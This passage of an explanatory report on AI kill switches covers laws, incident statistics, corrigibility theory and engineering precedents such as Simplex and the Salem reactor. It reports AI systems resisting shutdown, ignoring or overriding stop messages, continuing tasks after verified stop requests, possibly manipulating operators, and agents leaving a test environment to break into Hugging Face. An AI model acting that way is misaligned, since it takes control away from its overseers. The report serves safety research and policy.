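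Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Trained staff and automatic systems therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish cutting the power immediately from bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power. On some escalators, an ordinary stop slows the steps gently, while the emergency button stops them at once and may make people fall.

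An agent can have a controlled stop too. The program lets it finish its current step, such as moving one customer's record, and then gives it no more. This leaves the data in better order but gives a dangerous agent time for one more action. The company can limit the risk by allowing, say, 30 seconds for a controlled stop and then cutting the agent off even if it hasn't finished. If the current step is the danger, the staff should cut the agent off immediately and repair the data afterwards. Cutting the electricity is a poor first choice because it may destroy the logs that show what needs repair.

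The people who rely on a system may also suffer when it stops. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to recover. A loss on this scale is possible without AI. In early September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that essential institutions may fail together when they depend on the same models. Shutting down a widely used model would interrupt them all at once. Perez therefore wants hospitals, banks and utilities to have a duty to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to sort patients by urgency or authorise payments.

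The company might define "off" to mean that, within 60 minutes of the first visible sign, the run gets no further output from the model, every service refuses its credentials, every program it started has ended, and staff have cancelled its pending orders. Staff also have a list of its completed actions, so that they can repair what is repairable. A person can check each of these items, but each needs a separate check.

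### Responses short of a shutdown

If one run a day turned dangerous and the company shut down its whole service for an hour each time, it would lose about 42,000 runs a day, nearly all of them harmless. Staff who know this will hesitate to act, but milder responses make the decision easier.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the shutdown bill that Representative Ted Lieu and a colleague introduced in July, lists such measures. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring AI companies to be able to use them, but would not have to impose that requirement.

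Throttling slows a system down. If an agent sends 600 letters an hour and the company cuts this to 60, only 60 bad letters go out instead of 600 when the company takes an hour to respond. Throttling does not help when a single action does the damage.

Restricting a system removes only some of its powers. For example, the company could block payments but let the agent go on writing letters. OpenAI restricted Astra, a model then in development, in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Development continued, but OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and placed the model in isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools.

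Falling back means switching to an earlier version or another system. This works well if a recent update caused the trouble, but not if the earlier version has the same fault. The company also has to keep the earlier version ready to run. A fallback can apply to only some requests. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

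Having several options can slow the decision, since staff may try a mild response and wait to see whether it works while the danger continues. It is usually better to start with a response that is certain to end the danger, then restore functions. The company can suspend any single run as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, because that disrupts very little. If the monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand, it interrupts 1,000 harmless runs a day, which is a tolerable nuisance. Shutting down the whole service that often would be unacceptable, so the company can keep that response for cases in which several runs show the same fault.

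### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez also studied how often anything stops a harmful AI system in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near harm involving AI. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents, and he set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the other 1,400 independently. Perez removed 187 in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

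Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, or 52% of all incidents, a stop was possible in principle but unavailable at the time.

A switch works only if someone decides to use it, as the 340 unused stops show. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes people passed without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

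Of the 632 incidents with no available stop, 126 lacked the technical means to stop the system. In the other 506, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to compel their use. Only 32 of the 241 stops that did occur came from a technical cutoff inside the system, the kind most people would call a kill switch. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts, and platforms or cloud providers.

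The coding is reliable enough to support some of these conclusions. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been available. Corrected for chance agreement, the scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such scores can understate agreement when most incidents fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and reclassified five.

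The finding that most harmful systems were not stopped holds despite these doubts. It was true of 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. The division between legal and technical causes is much less certain. Perez's instructions classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. As a test, Perez counted as technical the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. Counting all 331 as technical would lower it to 28%.

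The database also records only what people reported. A switch that prevents harm seldom makes the news, so the 80% doesn't measure how often switches fail on demand. The database also has few cases relevant to a company with a software agent. Its agentic systems include self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 35 agentic cases with no available stop, 30 lacked the technical means, and only six of those 30 involved software agents. Perez found two cases of a system resisting a stop in the whole collection.

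### What the rules require

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published provisional advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. The advice followed several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. It also says they should limit the agent's access and monitor what it does, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

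The NCSC wants agents to work only in sandboxes, which are environments closed off from other systems. An agent that cannot reach other systems leaves less for a kill switch to stop. DIGIT reports that, for riskier uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight and named people who are responsible for the agent. Naming them in advance should save time when somebody has to decide. The NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone to control an agent.

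Binding rules are rarer. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for a stop in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. The table compares them with the American bill and a European rule for automated trading, as they stood in early October 2026.

| Rule | What people must be able to stop | When | Who decides | Status |
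|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Inference, user access, particular accounts or patterns of use, the whole system | After a defined incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Bill before a House subcommittee |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | A high-risk system in operation | When the overseer judges it necessary | The person overseeing the system | Law, but the duty does not yet apply |
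| RTS 6 (EU) | Trading orders not yet executed | In an emergency | The trading firm | Applies since 2018 |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (South Korea) | The technology and the service | When life or health is in imminent danger | Head of any central government agency | In force |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence (Vietnam) | The AI system | After a serious incident | Developer, provider or state agency | In force since March 2026 |

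RTS 6 is the closest match to the payment example. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Unlike most AI rules, it covers instructions the firm has already sent, but it does not reverse completed trades. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

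Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give human overseers a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Act sets no time limit for halting and does not define a safe state. High-risk systems are those with particular uses, such as hiring, so an agent that writes ordinary business letters may not count as one. An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

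No public authority can press the Article 14 stop button. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it.

The American bill would create a more direct power. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would therefore probably not cover a developer that only publishes weights. After an order, a company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it has complied. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

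The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not require a company to test its switch before an emergency. The company must "maintain a technical capability", but the Secretary has to check compliance only after the company confirms that it has carried out an order, though the Secretary could investigate earlier. Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose switch failed on the first real order could avoid a penalty by repairing it within a month.

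The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. There is a good reason for this, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and might do so less often if they had to report each result to the government. But the exclusion may be too wide. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking ability in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it does not define "other structured testing", so a lawyer could argue that the attack was part of a test and gave the Secretary no power to act. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its drafters can hardly have had this case in mind. They could fix the problem by excluding only events whose effects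 stay inside the test environment.

California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled, but the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The state's current law on advanced models, S.B. 53, requires developers to report serious incidents but gives nobody the power to stop a model. The authority that the governor's office now describes as a kill switch would therefore be new.

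### Objections to a state power to shut systems down

Critics fear that officials will act on weak evidence. After a government order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, the company accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe systems, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The American bill partly provides such a process. It defines the incidents that permit an order, and a company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days. But a request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and the request fails if the Secretary has not answered within five days. The bill also sets no end date for an order. Perez suggests that an order should give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting the system.

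Regulators in other fields already act before they have all the evidence. The US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes. Few people would now say it should have waited. But the crashes were public and there were other aircraft to fly, whereas much of the evidence about an AI model is held by its developer.

A shutdown may also harm people who depend on the system, and the bill only partly addresses this. It allows milder measures and requires any order to be proportionate to the incident, but not to the disruption the order would cause. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. Adding it there would be a simple improvement.

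Speed is a more basic limit. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has occurred. The company has 15 days to report an incident. A state power of this kind will not stop a dangerous run within 60 minutes. It is more useful as a backup when a company cannot or will not stop its own system, and it gives companies a reason to build a switch they might otherwise neglect.

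Finally, an official channel for stopping systems could attract impostors. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The danger is greatest where a remote command acts directly on a machine. Under the American bill, the order goes to a company, whose staff can check that it is genuine, though checking takes up some of the time they have to act.

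## Relying on the system's willingness to be stopped

The easiest way for the company's staff to stop a run is to tell the agent to stop. An agent that obeys can also cancel its pending orders and list what it has done. But this switch works only if the agent obeys. Obeying is one of the agent's behaviours, so the company cannot prove that the agent will obey in every case, just as it cannot prove that the agent will never do anything dangerous.

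Tests of whether an agent obeys stop messages can also mislead, because the runs that need stopping are unusual. Suppose there are a million runs a day, the agent obeys a stop message in 99.9% of all runs, and one run in a million turns dangerous. Whatever makes a run dangerous may also make the agent ignore the message half the time. The average would still be 99.9%, but the switch would fail in about 180 dangerous runs a year.

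Researchers have asked what would give a system a reason to accept being stopped, because a system with almost any goal does better by staying on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

### The off-switch game

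Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that a system can also have a reason to leave its switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to get the best result for the human but is unsure what that is.

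Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best by deferring because the human's decision supplies information the robot lacks.

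If the human errs 20% of the time, there is a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance that the action is good and goes ahead, and a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance that it is bad and goes ahead. Deferring is then worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4, still better than acting. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring to the same human only 7.5, so the robot no longer defers.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Acting | Switching off | Deferring |
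|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 9 | 0 | 7.5 |

In these figures, deferring beats acting only when the robot thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. If p is the robot's confidence and e is the human's error rate, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), so deferring is worth more only when 1 − p is larger than e. With a human who errs 20% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 80% sure.

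A system should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the robot decides whether to defer from its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it is 95% sure that its action is right when the true probability is 60%, it acts and gets an average payoff of 2, although deferring would have yielded 4. People want a kill switch largely for systems that are confidently mistaken, but in this model those systems bypass it.

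*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the robot in the example would bypass the human even though it is only 85% sure. Designers cannot just make the robot very unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so it would be greater for an agent with many tools.

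The result rests on several assumptions. The most important is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, since a robot with a different goal gains nothing from the human's veto. The robot must also treat the human's decision as evidence. If it treats the off switch as a random event, deferring is a random choice between acting and switching off, which can't be better than choosing the better option directly. The model also covers only a single decision, with the human as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

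The game shows that willingness to be stopped can follow from other properties, such as good aims and realistic confidence. Designers can work towards those properties, but that does not make the company's agent easier to verify, because nobody can inspect a large model and determine its aims or its estimate of how often the staff make mistakes.

### Building the disposition in

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out the requirements for corrigibility that Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent must tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, must tend to repair safety measures that break, and must preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

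Simple rewards do not make a system willing to be stopped. If an agent expects 100 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off, it gains by preventing the shutdown. If the designer offers 150 points for being switched off, the agent gains by causing a shutdown, perhaps by alarming the staff. Offering exactly what the agent would have earned by continuing removes both incentives, but leaves it merely indifferent to being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve.

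An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to repair a broken switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds that indifference does not make an agent honest or ensure that agents it creates will accept shutdown, so stopping one program may leave others running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats the decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, and considers the shutdown complete only when every subagent has stopped too.

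Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different problem in 2016, which is that a system may learn to avoid interruptions while it is still being trained. For example, if staff interrupt an agent whenever it starts a large payment, it may learn to split payments into small ones that nobody interrupts. They modelled an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. They showed that certain learning methods still learn the best behaviour for the given reward, as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions are not too frequent. These methods estimate the value of the best available action, regardless of which action the agent actually took.

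This keeps the agent from learning through experience to avoid interruptions. An agent that already understands the switch could still work out that disabling it would help with the task. The agent also learns to pursue whatever reward its designers specified, even a badly chosen one.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the shutdown problem as three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a button, must neither prevent nor cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that these requirements conflict if the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Many people would regard these conditions as part of being rational. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself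 if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. Their request is evidence that something is going wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences may prefer to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it tampers with the button after they have told it to stop. Thorstad concludes that nobody has yet shown it is hard to build agents that would stop when a catastrophe is at stake.

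This is a good reply to the claim that advanced systems are bound to resist, but the company needs positive evidence that its own agent will obey. The company would also have to verify that the agent respects people's wishes, because that is another claim about its behaviour.

Thornley's remedy is to train agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, only between lives of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to postpone the end of the game. The agents learned to choose each length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

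These agents perform worse than ordinary ones. If the long game offers 100 coins and the short one offers 1, an ordinary agent takes the 100, while one of these agents averages about 50. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. The loss may be acceptable in a dangerous system. However, success on a grid is weak evidence of how a large language model would behave.

### Ranking obedience above the task

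Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all the requirements of corrigibility in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, and earn reward from outcomes that people consider catastrophic. His alternative uses five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and pursuing the task.

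The weights on these objectives are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 2. If the task reward always lies between −10 and +10, acting without approval can gain at most 20 points from the task. Leaving the other objectives aside, any weight above 10 on waiting makes the loss from acting without approval larger than that gain. The agent therefore waits no matter how confident it is, which removes the main weakness of the off-switch game.

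In practice, a system would have to learn the five scores from data, and the learned scores would contain errors. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most proportional to these errors, so it is low if the errors are small enough.

The guarantee for many decisions is much weaker. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score for one step and γ is the present value of a point earned one step later. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, and the other conditions make M more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1, which means the agent must value the next step less than a tenth as much as the current one. With γ this low, the bound on the chance of a violation over ten steps is more than a billion times the bound for one step. An agent that plans a long task cannot be so short-sighted,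 so the theorem provides little assurance about the company's agent.

Nayebi's result that corrigibility can be checked over a limited horizon applies even to agents that an attacker has modified. But it helps only if someone can describe both the agent and its environment exactly, and the company cannot describe its customers, their banks and the web that way. The result also doesn't cover what happens after the last step checked.

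Nayebi regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, mainly finding enough good data to teach the five scores. Existing measures of honesty and side effects work for exchanges of about 4,000 tokens, and he says agents working for hours with tools will need richer data. That description is fair, but the company still has to show that a learned system behaves correctly in cases nobody has tried.

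### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of being helpful if it cannot achieve the first. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, but the inner one is weak enough for any AI with dangerous abilities to break out of it. A button just outside the inner sandbox shuts the AI down.

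For example, the designers could set up a website that triggers a shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would then visit the site immediately. The advantage is that, as with a boiler valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, nobody has to notice the danger or decide to act.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous AI, and acknowledges that the proof assumes a lot. It assumes that every dangerous ability comes with an easier way out of the inner sandbox, and that abilities grow gradually enough for developers to try an AI that can escape but is not yet dangerous. It also assumes that this AI shuts itself down at once and that the developers then stop building stronger ones.

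Any of these may fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, and an AI previously trained to complete every objective may postpone its shutdown until it has finished its other work. Developers who want that work done may keep strengthening the inner sandbox. People might also come to depend on an AI that one day finds a way to shut itself down.

The scheme still relies on the system's cooperation, because the AI has to want the shutdown and act on it. It also responds only to unusual abilities, and the company's agent needed none to send $40,000 to a fraudulent supplier because it already had valid credentials.

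### How often agents obey

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measured whether agents obey a stop message while carrying out a harmful task. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as collecting personal data. A stop message on the second page of each run is the only way to stop the agent, as it would be for a website owner with no access to the model. Every agent that has not already refused the task receives the message, so the results measure only whether agents obey it. In real use, some agents would never see the message, so fewer would stop.

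Lee and colleagues tested four kinds of message on five models. The most effective kind immediately stopped 47% of the runs that reached it, averaged over models and types of agent, and the least effective stopped 4%. The best single result was 98%, for one model in one type of agent. When the agents had prior instructions to ignore such messages, the rate for the most effective kind fell to 16%. If the company needed its switch once a day, a 47% success rate would mean about 193 failures a year, and even 98% would mean about seven.

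The messages also stopped harmless agents. One model completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks with no message, but only 22% with the most effective kind of message and less than 1% with the second most effective. Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 98% and 16% is far too large to be noise.

Agents have a good reason to ignore a stop message on a web page, since anyone could have written it. The company can give its agent a way to check who sent the message. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting stop requests into records of software work and letting the agent verify a digital signature. In 63,000 tests on seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and the worst model failed in 11.7% of cases on one kind of task. Some agents continued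 even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the work.

Without the signature check, models usually obeyed much less reliably. Claude Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23% on one set of tasks. Some of the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also easy to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 unauthorised requests the researchers hid in its data, whereas Fable 5 stopped for one. A signature check is therefore well worth having, because it helps agents both obey staff and ignore impostors.

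Four of the models had no recorded failures in 3,000 tests each, based on 50 real conversations with software developers. If those tests were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. But if a model responds in much the same way throughout a conversation, there are effectively only 50 trials, and the bound is 6%, or up to 22 failures a year for the company.

The tests also begin only when the shutdown request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The tests do not cover agents that pursue their own goals acquired in training, and these agents may resist shutdown more. In other experiments, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, but the settings were artificial, and no serious harm was at stake in the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive.

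The company should still send a signed stop message first and allow the 30 seconds for a controlled stop, because most runs will probably end that way. But when it estimates how often its switch works, it should count only the cutoff that follows.

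## Keeping the switch independent of the system it stops

A cutoff that does not need the agent's cooperation can be far simpler than the agent. Suppose the company fits a relay to each server's power supply, and a control desk sends the relay a steady "keep running" signal. If the signal stops, a timer counts to 60 seconds and then the relay opens. The signal is on or off, the relay is open or closed, and the timer has 61 readings, so the device has 2 × 2 × 61 = 244 states. A computer can check all of them in well under a second.

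This is the best reason to trust a kill switch when nobody can verify the system behind it. It applies only if the switch is independent, meaning that the agent cannot interfere with it and no single fault can disable it when the company needs it.

### A simple program that guards a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008) illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but they cannot prove the same of a fast one. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change them. A small verified program then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always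 correct, even if someone replaces the fast program with a bad one.

Control systems such as autopilots are harder, because often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, combines an unverified complex controller with a simple controller and a decision module, both verified. The decision module lets the complex controller operate until its next command might put the system in a state that the simple controller could not rescue it from. It then hands control to the simple controller.

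*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A driverless truck heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, its state is still admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable.

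The decision module must start braking slightly before the 40-metre mark because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second and the truck can gain 3 metres per second every second, the truck could travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. Stopping would then take 41.2 metres, so the module must start braking just over 43 metres from the wall. This calculation uses the truck's speed, brakes and engine, and requires no information about the program that drives it.

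The unverified controller can also be a person. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that predicts when the pilot is about to hit the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a hard turn. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the simple controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up. Sha's own example is the Boeing 777, whose complex flight software has a backup based on the control rules of the older Boeing 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

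The guarantee requires a boundary that instruments can measure and a safe state that the system can still reach. Later work has relaxed other requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the simple controller is safe. But designers still have to know which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching works only as well as this knowledge allows.

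The simple part must also keep running when the complex part fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module. Proving these programs correct does not help if they are not running. Sha and his collaborators therefore worked on putting the simple controller on a separate chip, where an operating system crash could not affect it.

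### Unproven agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the programme made 21 test flights by September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, as FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports. In the last stage, an agent flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

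Nobody had proved that the agents were safe. The Defense Department described the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods". *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. That leaves open whether they did so on other flights. Since nobody used the control in the dogfights, they are not evidence that it would have worked.

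The stronger protection was an automatic system of "safety trips", which The Air Current says monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disengages the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and gives the safety pilot control. The system was first proven in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged for the AI flights. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet he rated every flight as no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

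Gray took part in the programme, so this is an insider's judgement. 21 flights are also too few to confirm it statistically. The design is a better reason for confidence, because engineers could rewrite the agents every night without affecting the trips. An official quoted in Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* credited the trip system with letting a related team revise its agents and fly them again within hours. The Air Force has still kept people on board. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* reported in February 2026 that test pilots fly in the aircraft so that they can disengage the AI.

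The same aircraft also showed how a proof can miss reality by a small amount. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that takes over gradually instead of all at once. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a number that measures how close the aircraft is to its limits, and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The computer predicts what would happen if the aircraft started the turn now and calculates the smallest margin, h, that would remain. It then blends the two commands:

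**Command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)**

The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to zero, and the pilot has full control. When no margin remains, h is zero, λ is one, and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

On five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits, including a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. In one test, the system had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g by capping the command. In the mathematical model, the load never goes beyond the commanded value, so the cap is enough to prove that the load stays within the limits. The real aircraft responded with a slight delay and exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Designers can allow for such errors by setting the cap a little below the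 true limit, but only if they know how large the errors can be.

### Two failures at Salem

The Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey had a kill switch made of two circuit breakers. Electric power passed through both to hold the control rods above the core. Opening either breaker would cut the power, and the rods would drop and stop the reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* analyses what happened there in February 1983.

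On 22 February, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the water level falling, shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators concentrated on why the operators had stepped in, and they missed the breaker failure. On 25 February both breakers failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. A review after this second failure revealed that the automatic shutdown had failed both times.

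Each breaker had two opening mechanisms. One released a latch when its coil lost power, and the other, called the shunt trip, worked when its coil received power. The automatic system used only the first mechanism, and the latch had stuck in both breakers. The manual control used both mechanisms, so the shunt trip opened the breakers. The relay in the company's server also releases on loss of power. This is a standard fail-safe design, but it does not protect against a part that jams.

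The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance and notes that the regulator had warned plants about closely related problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981. The reactor was at no more than 20% power both times, and no damage followed. But the NRC later estimated that each event had about a 1 in 430 chance of damaging the core, assuming operators would fail to shut the reactor down by hand one time in ten.

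The NRC ordered plants like Salem to make the automatic system operate the shunt trip too, and to test the different mechanisms separately. In 1984 it also adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, to deal with failures of a reactor's normal shutdown system. The rule requires pressurised-water reactors such as Salem to have equipment that is "diverse from the reactor trip system" from the sensor's output to the final device. This equipment automatically starts an emergency water supply and shuts off the turbine. At Salem's type of plant, it limits the damage from a failed shutdown but doesn't provide another way to drop the rods. Some other designs must have that second way as well. Waterford 3's *Compliance with 10CFR50.62* (1988), for example, describes a diverse shutdown system for that plant.

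Plant owners and regulators disagreed about how different the backup had to be from the main system. In 1988 the Brunswick plant installed a backup whose trip units, the parts that determine when it acts, were similar to those in the main system. The plant's owner argued that the two systems still differed because the backup worked by applying power. The NRC's staff rejected the design, and the agency denied an appeal by the owners' group (NRC, 1990).

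Diverse mechanisms may not protect against poor maintenance, since a plant that neglects one may neglect the other. NRC minutes show that W. Kerr asked at a review meeting how a diverse system would fix poor maintenance and poor management. At Salem, though, different hardware did help, because the shunt trip still worked when the other mechanism was worn.

### What a shared fault does to the odds

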